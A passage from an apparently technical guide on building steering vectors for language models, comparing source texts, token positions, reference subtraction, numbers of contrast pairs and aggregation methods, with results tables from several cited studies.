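- adopting a tone or style, such as angry or emoji-heavy (7 targets)
- refusing every request (1 target)
- giving false or nonsensical answers (1 target)

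Each vector came from 16 source prompts and was added while the model answered generic questions such as "What supports creativity?" Another language model judged whether the answer showed the behaviour and was still readable, so an output that only repeated "cat" counted as a failure.

Ye and colleagues always steered by plain addition. They turned activations into vectors in five ways, two of which subtract a reference. For each, they searched over the layer to read from, the layer to steer and the strength, and kept the best score. The table gives success rates averaged over the construction methods and the four families.

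| Text | Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
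| Answer only | Average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Averaging over answer-only texts, with no instruction in front of them, is the worst combination of text and token position, but it is common. Jorgensen and colleagues did much the same with loving texts. Although every answer-only text shows the target behaviour, directions extracted from these texts steer less than half as well as directions from prompts in which the behaviour has not yet appeared.

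An engineer who plans to use a difference in means should look at that method separately, because the overall averages include methods that work much less well. For Gemma, reading the last token of the prompt gave a success rate of 0.206 with nothing subtracted and 0.767 with a reference subtracted. The full results for Gemma with a difference in means are less one-sided than the averages:

| Text | Readout | Tone or style | Everyday thing | Nonsense | Refusal | Average |
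|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.934 | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.954 | 0.611 | 0.957 | 0.050 | 0.643 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.690 | 0.847 | 0.971 | 0.037 | 0.637 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.969 | 0.742 | 0.957 | 0.475 | 0.786 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.789 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.625 | 0.496 |
| Answer only | Average | 0.670 | 0.185 | 0.014 | 0.425 | 0.324 |

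Here, averaging over the prompt and answer does slightly better than reading the last token of the prompt. The best choice differs by behaviour, and for refusal it is the last token of the answer alone. Refusal and nonsense had only one target each, so their results may be peculiar to those targets. Still, averaging over answers alone is worst or close to worst for every behaviour except refusal.

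### Before the behaviour and after it

Ye and colleagues explain their results by noting that, at the end of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to act on it. They call the activation at this point an execution-boundary state. Once the behaviour has appeared, the activation may contain a record of it without being useful for producing it again. Refusal on Gemma fits this account well. Adding the refusal to the prompt and reading the last token, where the refusal is already complete, lowers success from 0.537 to 0.037. But the same change raises success for everyday things and nonsense, so the account does not cover every case.

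For a more direct test, they wrote prompts that break off just before the behaviour. One version begins with an instruction, another with three worked examples, and a hybrid with both. All three then give a new question and the opening words of its answer. Reading the last token of the hybrid prompts gave the best success rates: 0.389 on Llama, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.625 on Gemma. Averaging over the tokens of the same prompts lowered the rates to 0.298, 0.527 and 0.551.

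Prompts with examples but no instruction are a problem for this account. They also stop just before the behaviour, yet reading their last token gave only 0.160, 0.201 and 0.281, hardly better than averaging over answers alone. Ye and colleagues suggest that examples may not reliably prepare the model for the behaviour. A simpler explanation is that much of the effect comes from the explicit instruction, and that answer-only texts do badly partly because they lack one. The instruction isn't sufficient either, since reading the last token of a prompt with its answer gave poor results overall.

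Instructions and examples seem to act through partly different components. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors, the task-performing vectors of the previous section, from both kinds of prompt. For each kind of vector, they selected the 20 attention heads (units that run in parallel within a layer) that contributed most. The two sets shared only four heads in the Llama-3.1-8B models and seven in the Llama-3.2-3B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though in some cases adding the same vector twice did about as well. If the target is an instruction, subtracting a reference made of examples may therefore leave a large remainder, even if both describe the same task.

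### The relation-completion test

In an emoji-heavy answer, most tokens come after some emoji and before others, so averaging over them mixes activations from before and after the behaviour. Ye and colleagues wanted a task that finishes as soon as the answer appears. They used 958 input–output pairs from 16 relations, including word to antonym, country to capital and element to chemical symbol. For the antonym of "big", the model has to work out "small" before writing it and has nothing left to work out afterwards.

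One set of vectors came from the last token before the answer, and another came from averaging over text that already contained the answer. The methods that subtract a reference used prompts in the same format whose words followed a random mapping, so the reference was well matched. The results were scored by string matching, so they don't depend on a judge.

On all three models, vectors taken from before the answer worked much better than vectors taken from text containing it, though these still had a small effect. Examples without an instruction also did well, unlike in the behavioural tests.

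However, the comparison changes more than the timing. The texts with answers have no instruction or worked examples, and the readout switches from one token to an average. "Big" followed by "small" is also only one pair of words, whereas three worked examples establish a pattern. Reading the same full prompt one token before the answer and one token after it would have isolated the effect of timing. The test shows that completed word pairs are a poor source for a task vector, but timing may explain only part of the difference.

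### Removing the shared component

Ye and colleagues also asked why answer-based vectors work at all. Their hypothesis was that these vectors contain some of the direction found just before the behaviour. For each target, they extracted that direction, u, from the prompts that break off early, then removed it from the answer-based vector v:

v′ = v − ((v · u)/|u|²) u

The subtracted term is the part of v that lies along u, so v′ is at right angles to u. They then repeated the steering test with v′.

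| Source of v | Model | Success before removal | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer, averaged | Gemma | 0.521 | 0.305 |
| Prompt and answer, averaged | Llama | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| Prompt and answer, averaged | Qwen | 0.527 | 0.334 |
| Answer only, averaged | Gemma | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| Answer only, averaged | Llama | 0.119 | 0.087 |
| Answer only, averaged | Qwen | 0.193 | 0.123 |

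Success fell in all six cases, so the answer-based vectors share a useful component with the activations from just before the behaviour. But around 60% of the success remained for vectors from the prompt and answer, and 64% to 74% of it remained for vectors from the answer alone. Either the answer-based vectors contain other useful components, or one direction doesn't capture everything the model computes before the behaviour.

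The test also can't show that the shared component is specifically about preparing to act. Because the direction u steers well, it must contain much of the target feature, and removing that feature would weaken any vector for the same target. A useful control would be to remove an equally effective direction extracted from answers.

### Tail subtraction

An activation read just before the behaviour still encodes the question's topic, the opening of the answer and the chat format. Ye and colleagues introduce tail subtraction, which uses a reference that repeats exactly this local material.

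The target in their example is "dog". The full prompt starts with an instruction to answer with a short sentence about dogs, which the assistant acknowledges. Worked examples follow, each with an answer that mentions a dog. The prompt ends with a new question about what helps the user feel less stressed and an answer that breaks off after "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", where the next word should be "dog".

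The reference, called the tail, is the final question and the unfinished answer with nothing in front of them. To extract the vector:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the activation at the last token, "my".
2. Run it on the tail alone and record the activation at the same word.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first.
4. Repeat with other questions and average the differences.

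In the notation of the first section, let t be the content of the question and the unfinished answer, and r everything in the earlier turns other than the target feature:

full prompt = pf + b + t + r

tail = qf + b + t

full prompt − tail = (p − q)f + r

The offset b and the local content t cancel. The tail's own amount of the feature, q, should be small but not zero, because "less stressed with my" already makes a pet somewhat likely. The remainder r is a non-neutral component. In the dog example it probably includes the effect of having received any instruction, as well as brevity, because the instruction asks for a short sentence. Any effect of absolute position also remains, because the last word comes later in the full prompt than in the tail.

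The study's ordinary contrast instead uses reference prompts with the same template as the target prompts, but with a neutral instruction, neutral examples and different unfinished answers. This should cancel most of the effect of having received an instruction, but it leaves the mismatch between the unfinished answers. Averaging over many prompts won't remove that mismatch if the target answers tend to stop at "with my" and the neutral ones stop elsewhere.

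| Method | Model | Target prompts only | Ordinary contrast | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Gemma | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Mean | Llama | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Mean | Qwen | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |
| First principal component | Gemma | 0.613 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| First principal component | Llama | 0.226 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| First principal component | Qwen | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.770 |

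Tail subtraction was best in every row, and it nearly eliminated the difference between the mean and the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation). On Gemma, the first principal component did more than twice as well as the mean with target prompts only, but the two were level with tail subtraction. An engineer who can match the tail exactly therefore has little to gain from using a more elaborate method than averaging.

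These results are the best evidence so far that the choice of reference matters beyond cancelling the common offset, since the ordinary contrast cancels the offset too. They don't establish whether it helps to match the ending exactly or to avoid a neutral instruction, which may itself push the model towards something. A neutral instruction followed by the same tail would combine both kinds of matching and would be easy to add to the comparison.

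To motivate the method, Ye and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the activations for the full prompt and its tail, which was 0.77 on Gemma, 0.82 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama. After subtraction, the cosine similarity between the remainder and the full activation was 0.24 on Gemma, 0.23 on Qwen and 0.52 on Llama. They conclude that the activations on Gemma and Qwen consist largely of local content unrelated to the target.

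The cosines are weak evidence for this conclusion. Holmström and colleagues found even higher average cosines between randomly paired activations, so these values may mostly reflect the common offset. Comparing each full prompt with the tail of a different prompt would have separated the two explanations. The cosines also don't predict which models benefit most. Ye and colleagues describe the gains as largest on Gemma and Qwen, but in their table, tail subtraction improved the mean vectors by 0.378 on Llama and 0.319 on Qwen, compared with using target prompts alone.

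### How far to trust the scores

Ye and colleagues report the best score from a grid of settings, chosen using the same questions they scored. This overstates the performance an engineer would get with settings fixed in advance, and it could favour a source that does well at only one unusual setting. To check, they repeated the central comparisons, choosing settings on one set of questions and testing them on another. Reading the last token of the prompt still beat averaging over answers alone, by 0.198 on Llama, 0.287 on Qwen and 0.281 on Gemma. These gains are less than 10% smaller than those from the original grid.

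The check covers only comparisons with the weakest source. It doesn't support the much smaller lead of the prompt's last token over the averaged prompt and answer (0.476 versus 0.426), and it doesn't include tail subtraction.

The size of the differences also depends on the judge. The original judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 outputs. When Ye and colleagues rescored the outputs with a more lenient model, success on Llama rose from 0.119 to 0.589 for averaged answers and from 0.336 to 0.797 for the last token of the prompt. Averaged answers were still the worst of the six rescored sources on every model, but on Llama the last token's success rate was now about a third higher than theirs, rather than nearly three times as high.

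These results come from adding one vector to three fairly small models. Ye and colleagues did not test larger models, models without instruction training, long texts, or conversations in which steering continues over several turns.

### The persona vectors method

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which extracts directions for character traits, is the main opposing work. Its method is now common. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, follows it by averaging over all tokens of the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chen and colleagues had already compared source texts for a small set of persona traits and reached a different conclusion, presumably in favour of averaging over the answer.

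In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) write five instructions that call for each trait and five that call for its opposite, such as polite and impolite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A separate model scores the answers, and they keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They then run the model on each prompt with its answer, average the activations over the answer tokens, and subtract the average for the opposite trait to get the steering direction. They also compute the average over the prompt and the activation at its last token, but they don't report how well those steer.

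Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the conditions tested. The persona method averages over only the answer tokens, but the model processes them with the instruction in front. The answer-only texts in Ye and colleagues have no instruction. Their condition closest to the persona method averages over the prompt and answer together, and it was the second-best source overall. It was the best for tone and style on Gemma with a difference in means, scoring 0.969 against 0.934 for the last token of the prompt. So the newer data aren't evidence against including the answer in the average for the kind of target that Chen and colleagues studied.

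The best position probably also depends on the kind of behaviour. Politeness runs through a whole answer, so most of the answer's tokens come just before more polite text. It makes sense to average over the answer for traits like this, as long as the instruction stays in the text, because doing so collects many useful activations. If the model completes the behaviour in a word or two, as when it names a capital city, it makes sense to read the last token of the prompt.

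The last token is not always the best position to read from. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) recorded activations from Llama 3.3 70B while it answered as one of 406 fictional characters, then steered it on a task where it chose between outgoing and reserved self-descriptions. Vectors from activations averaged over the prompt worked most reliably, those averaged over the answer worked less reliably, and those from the last token of the prompt failed. They computed the vectors by regression on personality scores, without subtracting a reference, so the ranking may not hold for a difference in means.

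The other comparison is in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which found that, for steering a model towards a particular language, averaging over tokens worked better than reading the last one. Every word of a text carries information about its language, while the last token may be a full stop.

### Which token is last

In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is usually not a word the user wrote, because the chat template adds a few tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn. In Llama 3.1, these include a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break.

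Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracted vectors for 512 concepts from each of these four tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. Their target prompts began with an instruction such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage, and their reference prompts had no such instruction. The share of concepts that they could steer varied greatly:

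| Token read | Fears | Moods | Average over five kinds of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |

These figures come from a supervised method for finding the direction, but Davarmanesh and colleagues report a similar pattern for differences in means. An engineer who tried only the line break might conclude that fears can't be steered, although reading three tokens earlier would have worked for most of them. On average, the line break was the second worst of the four positions, although the reasoning of Ye and colleagues implies that it should be the best because it comes immediately before the answer.

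At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token that attends most to the added instruction. This raised the average to 78.2%. A simpler precaution is to extract a vector at each template token, reading the target and reference at the same token, and compare the vectors on a few held-out questions.

### Seven prompt types with no winner

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that the source text had much less effect on steering success with multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. The seven prompt types were different combinations of three optional parts: an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, and a filled-in answer. They read the activation at the answer token if the prompt included a filled-in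 answer, and at the last token of the prompt otherwise. Each vector was a difference in means over 250 samples.

Vectors from the same dataset but different prompt types had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. At 0.07, two vectors are nearly at right angles, even though both are meant to represent the same behaviour. The highest values, from 0.61 upwards, were between prompt types that filled in the answer and added instructions, examples or both. Braun and colleagues suggest that the low values arise partly because choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations.

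Every type nevertheless shifted the model towards the behaviour on average, and none was clearly best across the datasets. With each type, steering shifted the model away from the behaviour on between 29% and 43% of test questions. Braun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the behaviour and how consistently the model represents it, which a later section discusses.

If timing mattered as much as Ye and colleagues argue, reading at the end of the prompt, before the behaviour, should have worked better than reading at a filled-in answer token, after it. But Braun and colleagues measured a shift in preference between two answers, at a fixed layer and mostly a fixed strength, while Ye and colleagues required a readable free-form answer that showed the behaviour. A filled-in answer also has an unusually well-matched reference, the same question with the other answer, which may make up for reading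 late.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that extends the experiments, notes that the test questions had the same format as the prompts with a filled-in answer and nothing else, which may have favoured vectors from those prompts. It also reports that datasets that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others, but that the agreement was much weaker for individual questions. Vectors from the five-example prompts often worked on different questions from the rest, and in many cases the correlation was negative. Two prompt types with the same average can therefore fail on different inputs, so an engineer choosing between them should compare their results on individual questions, in the format that the deployed model will receive.

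## Deciding how many references to use and which ones

An engineer can extract a steering vector from one contrast pair, a handful or several hundred. Running the model on another pair takes seconds, so most of the work is writing the texts and checking that they match. A vector from one pair keeps all of that pair's incidental content, while averaging over more pairs reduces whatever differs between them. The number needed depends on the behaviour, the format of the texts and how well they match.

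### One pair: a moral questionnaire in Norwegian

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tried the option that needs the fewest resources. They gave six language models a psychological questionnaire whose 30 questions measure five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), each scored from 6 to 36. Only three models, Gemma 4-E4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, passed a check of whether they responded to the questions' content.

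Each of their three steering vectors came from a single pair of Norwegian sentences, which in translation are:

| Intended effect | Target input | Reference input |
|---|---|---|
| More care and fairness | I care deeply about protecting vulnerable people and ensuring fair treatment for everyone | I don't care about vulnerable people or about fairness |
| More loyalty, authority and purity | I am loyal to my group, respect authority and look after traditions | I am not loyal, don't respect authority and don't care about traditions |
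| More loyalty, or more betrayal with the sign reversed | I am deeply loyal to my family, my group and my country, and will never let them down | I betray my family, my group and my country without hesitation |

Andersen and Dichas averaged the activations over all tokens of each sentence at layer 15, subtracted, and added five times the difference while the model answered. Gemma's scores changed as follows:

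| Vector added | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Loyalty, sign reversed | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

The care-and-fairness vector lowered the care and fairness scores, which it should have raised, and raised the other three. The vector for loyalty, authority and purity lowered all five scores. The loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it raised authority and purity by more. Reversing its sign should have lowered loyalty, but raised it by 1.0 points.

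The loyalty vector narrowed the spread of the five scores whether it was applied normally or reversed. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 12.6 points without steering, 3.7 with the vector and 4.7 with the vector reversed. Because the effect appears with either sign, it is unlikely to come from the meaning of the direction and looks more like a general disturbance. The effect was more extreme in the Qwen models, where the loyalty vector left all five scores within 0.13 points of one another. The other two vectors lowered Qwen3-14B's scores to about 8.8 and 7.0, close to the minimum.

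Andersen and Dichas also measured how far each profile was from the average of 1,282 Norwegian respondents, allowing for how much people vary. On Gemma, the reversed loyalty vector mostly flattened the profile, yet it reduced this distance from 5.42 to 1.87, so the distance alone would have made the vector look successful.

The models can distinguish between these concerns. When Andersen and Dichas added a description of a person with one set of values or the other to the prompt, the contrast between the two groups of concerns shifted by 20 to 33 points. The problem therefore lies in the vectors or in how they were added. Andersen and Dichas suspect that using a single pair caused the failure, but they didn't try averaging several pairs, and they used only one layer. They also chose the steering strength using NorMistral-7B, one of the models that had failed the check.

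All three pairs contrast a decent speaker with a callous one, and in two the reference is a negation. The vector for fairness could therefore mostly represent callousness or the word "not", and Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that they didn't check the pairs for differences in sentiment. Two of the pairs also differ in length (15 words against 10, and 17 against 12), so averaging over tokens may have left part of a massive first-token activation in the vector. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the third pair has 13 words on each side and did no better.

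A single pair of inputs gives only one difference vector, so an engineer can't estimate how much of it would change with other wording. Turner and colleagues got good results from single pairs, but they tried many and kept the ones that worked. Their approach is a reasonable way to find out whether steering at a given layer has any effect, provided the engineer tests each vector on questions that weren't used to choose it.

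### How quickly a vector settles

As the first section showed, independent scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of references. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the equivalent result for variance. When the target examples are fixed, the total variance of a difference in means equals the total variance of a single reference activation divided by the number of references.

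The target examples are also a sample, and adding references doesn't reduce the variance they contribute to the steering vector. If target and reference activations each have a total variance of 1, a vector computed from one target and a hundred references has a variance of 1 + 1/100, or 1.01. With ten of each, the variance is 1/10 + 1/10, or 0.2. A large bank of neutral text is therefore a poor substitute for more target inputs. Matched pairs reduce the variance further, because their shared content cancels.

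*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat depend on the number of contrast pairs. For each of 36 behaviours, the thesis computed a vector from 500 pairs, each a multiple-choice question with one answer or the other filled in. It then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and computed the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the full one. For most behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Vectors for the behaviours that responded best to steering came close to the full vector with fewer pairs.

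These cosines are somewhat inflated because each subset is part of the set it is compared with. Even if the differences had no common direction, the average of 150 would have a cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55, with the average of all 500. If the scatter is independent from pair to pair, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a cosine of only about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150.

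An engineer can estimate the number of pairs from a pilot set. In the thesis, a typical single difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The extra length is scatter that averaging cancels. If R is this ratio and the scatter is independent, the expected cosine between a vector from n pairs and the direction it would settle on with unlimited pairs is about

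1/√(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

| Number of pairs | R = 2 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A handful of pairs gives a rough estimate of the direction for the easier behaviours and a very poor one for the harder ones. Going beyond 250 pairs, the thesis's default, brings little improvement in either column. The pilot set needs at least a few dozen pairs, because scatter inflates an average over very few and makes R look too small.

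These numbers depend heavily on the format. In the thesis, when an instruction for or against the behaviour came before each question and the activation was read before any answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviours. The repeated instruction probably adds much the same difference to every pair, which would explain why so few pairs were enough. Part of that shared difference may come from the wording of the instruction.

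### More examples and stronger steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) studied how sample size affects the output. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, stock characters such as a pirate, and public figures. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, which gave 100 target and 100 reference inputs. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100.

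They report that vectors from more examples tolerate stronger steering. With a small set, the behaviour peaked at a low coefficient and then declined, while with a larger set it kept increasing over the range they tried. They consider about 10 examples enough to find the direction and say that using 100 or more reduces the noise. The evidence they show is thin, because their plot of sample size covers only one behaviour, a vegan persona.

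Part of this effect may come from the length of the vector. Scatter that hasn't averaged out makes a vector longer as well as less accurate. With R = 4, a vector from ten pairs is about 1.6 times as long as the vector that many pairs would converge to, but one from a hundred pairs is only 1.07 times as long. The same coefficient therefore steers less strongly with the larger set, so a higher coefficient would be usable. Bas and Novak did notice that the raw difference shrank as they added examples. Rescaling the vectors to a common length would show how much of the improvement comes from a better direction.

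They also found that the separation between target and reference had little relation to steering success, which gives little reason to pick the examples where the two are furthest apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the average score after steering (p = 0.756), so it explained about 0.2% of the variation. The rank correlation was −0.122. This isn't surprising, because a large raw separation could easily come from a topic or format that has nothing to do with the behaviour.

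It is a little unclear what they correlated, because they describe separation once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the examples' trait scores. They also compared different behaviours, so the result can't rule out that separation helps in choosing examples for a single behaviour. The thesis did find that separation divided by the scatter of the activations predicts success, but that measure belongs with the tests in a later section.

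Bas and Novak used the same number of examples for every behaviour, but the results varied widely. Steering scored 90.8 on average for personality traits and only 51.4 for public figures, although prompting the same model to play the public figures scored 89.1. They suggest that a vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply facts, such as those of Marie Curie's life. If they are right, writing more pairs about her would not help much.

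### Mean, principal component or classifier

Once there are several pairs, something has to turn them into one vector. Averaging the differences is the obvious way. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared it with three alternatives:

- the first principal component of the differences
- the first principal component of all the activations, targets and references together
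- the weights of a classifier trained to tell target activations from reference activations

Im and Li prove that the mean of the differences is optimal in a particular sense. They look for the one vector v that, when added to the reference activations, brings them as close as possible to their partners. Write Δ for the difference within a pair, μ for the average difference, and measure the error as squared distance. Then

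average of |Δ − v|² = average of |Δ − μ|² + |μ − v|²

The choice of v affects only the last term, which is zero when v = μ.

The theorem requires little beyond finite means, but it applies only when the engineer adds the same vector to every input and those inputs resemble the references. The error weights every direction in activation space equally, whether or not later layers use it. Any consistent difference between the two sets also counts as part of the desired change.

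The principal component has a different weakness. If every difference were the same vector, the mean would recover it exactly, but principal component analysis would find no direction. It normally subtracts the average difference first, which would leave only zeros. Without that subtraction, the leading direction would be that same vector. Whether the average was subtracted might help explain why Ye and colleagues found that the first principal component often did better than the mean, while *Steering Awareness* found it nearly useless.

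For the experiments, Im and Li used seven multiple-choice datasets and a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the datasets, the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour was:

| Method | Steering towards the behaviour | Steering away from it | Change where the model already favoured that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | 71.1% | 22.6% | −27.4 points |
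| First component of differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | −5.5 points |
| First component of activations | 53.0% | 44.8% | −6.3 points |
| Classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% | +7.6 points |

The mean did best in both directions, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The principal components had a length of 1, the classifier's vector was also much shorter than the mean, and Im and Li multiplied each vector by at most 3. Some of these vectors may have been too short to have any effect. On the dataset about accepting correction, for example, the first component of the activations gave 63.9% when steering towards the behaviour and 63.1% when steering away from it.

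The last column shows a drawback of using the mean of differences. On questions where the model already favoured the right answer, adding the mean made that answer less likely in all seven datasets, whereas adding the classifier's vector made it more likely in every one. The mean covers the full distance from reference to target, so adding it to an input that starts near the target overshoots. The classifier's vector also did best on three of the seven datasets for free-form answers.

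I would be wrong to treat the classifier as a safe default on that basis, however.

With a few hundred examples and thousands of dimensions, many boundaries separate the two sets perfectly. Im and Li warn that training on few samples can move the classifier's direction away from the mean difference. For most purposes, it makes sense to start with the mean difference and put the remaining effort into the pairs.

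### Choosing the examples

A dataset can contain less variety than its number of pairs suggests. Bas and Novak had 100 target inputs per behaviour, but these came from only five target prompts, each repeated with 20 questions. Averaging the inputs therefore reduces variation due to the questions more than variation due to the wording of the prompts. With this kind of dataset, adding a sixth and seventh prompt is more useful than adding more questions. Near-duplicates, such as the loving verses with almost identical opening lines in Jorgensen and colleagues' dataset, also add less variety than distinct examples would.

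Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, went to the other extreme and chose a single example with care. They wanted to stop vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from describing objects that aren't there. Their selection works like this:

1. Take a random subset of image questions and sample several answers to each from the model.
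2. Score every answer, giving a higher score for fewer invented objects.
3. Compute the variance of the scores for each question.
4. Keep the question with the highest variance.

A question has low variance when the model nearly always gets it right or nearly always gets it wrong. On a high-variance question, the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the same prompt yields both good and bad answers.

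Shi and colleagues do not subtract one answer's activation from the other's. They start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until adding it makes the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely, with a penalty for straying too far from a vector derived from the image. They then compared their chosen example with ten picked at random:

| Measure | No steering | Random example | Chosen example |
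|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 53.0% | 24.6% ± 2.0 | 25.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mentioned objects that are invented | 14.0% | 9.4% ± 1.2 | 7.4% ± 0.6 |
| Real objects mentioned | 81.0% | 67.4% ± 2.7 | 77.6% ± 1.0 |
| Combined score (F1) | 73.0 | 74.4 ± 2.0 | 79.9 ± 1.2 |

Choosing the example didn't reduce invention on every measure. Its main benefits were steadier results and captions that left out fewer real objects.

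The result doesn't carry over directly to subtraction, because an optimised vector only has to change the probabilities of the answers, while subtracting activations keeps everything that distinguishes the two texts. In Shi and colleagues' example, the good caption has two giraffes on a green hillside and the bad one has a giraffe with an ostrich. Subtracting the bad caption's activation would push the model away from mentioning ostriches as well as from making things up. The selection step could still be useful for finding contrast pairs, since both answers come from the same model and the same prompt. An engineer would need pairs from many such questions so that incidental details like the ostrich average out.

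Another idea is to prefer examples familiar to the model. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) found that familiar examples did about as well as random subsets of the same size, or slightly better, on a model with known training data, but worse than random subsets on another model.

### When to stop

A practical stopping rule is to add pairs until vectors from two separate halves of the data agree:

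1. Divide the pairs into two halves that share no prompts, questions or templates, as far as the material allows.
2. Extract a vector from each half and compute the cosine between them.
3. Repeat with several different divisions and average the cosines.
4. If the average is too low, add pairs to both halves and try again.

The halves shouldn't share prompts because shared wording makes them more likely to agree. Randomly dividing Bas and Novak's inputs would put all five target prompts in both halves, so the comparison would mostly test whether the questions matter.

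The final vector uses all the pairs, so it is more accurate than either half. If the halves have a cosine of s and their errors are independent, the expected cosine between the full vector and the direction it would settle on is about √(2s/(1 + s)):

| Cosine between halves | Estimated cosine of the full vector with the settled direction |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 |
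| 0.95 | 0.99 |

For most uses, it is sensible to stop adding pairs once the directions computed from each half of the set have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the similarity is still low after a few hundred pairs, the differences have little in common, and rewriting the pairs or narrowing the behaviour will probably help more than adding more.

Agreement between the two halves shows that the vector is stable, but it may still point in the wrong direction, because both halves contain any content that all the references share. With the cheerful references from the three-coordinate example in the first section, the vectors from the two halves would have a cosine of 1 with each other but only 0.71 with the target axis.

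In one real case from the thesis, prompts with an instruction and prompts with an instruction plus five worked examples both gave stable vectors from ten pairs, so each format would pass a split-half check almost immediately. But vectors from the formats without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Even if two vectors have a cosine of 0.44 with each other, at least one of them must have a cosine of 0.85 or less with the intended direction, whatever that direction is.

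A stricter check is to write the second half in a different format, or to have a different person or model write it. If each half gives a stable direction but the two directions differ, the format or authorship is probably affecting the result. If they agree, that is stronger evidence than agreement between halves written the same way, but both halves could still share a bias, such as a cheerful tone in every reference.

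## Setting the zero point of a correction vector

To remove a tendency from a model, an engineer needs to know how far to shift its activations as well as in which direction. If a model assumes that nurses are women, a correction that is too weak leaves some of that assumption in place, and one that is too strong makes the model assume they are men. The engineer therefore has to decide which activations count as neutral.

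### The correction formula

Let v be a steering direction with length 1, so that h·v is the projection of an activation h onto it. Let c be the projection of a neutral input. This c is a single number, the zero point, and has nothing to do with the content term c of the first section. The correction is

h′ = h − (h·v − c)v

The bracket measures how far the activation lies from neutral along v, and the formula subtracts that much. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives h′·v = c, so every input ends at the zero point along v. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same.

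Suppose that neutral inputs have a projection of 3 and that higher values mean more of the unwanted tendency:

| Input | Projection before | After, with c = 0 | After, with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the tendency | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Neutral | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Shows the opposite tendency | 1 | 0 | 3 |

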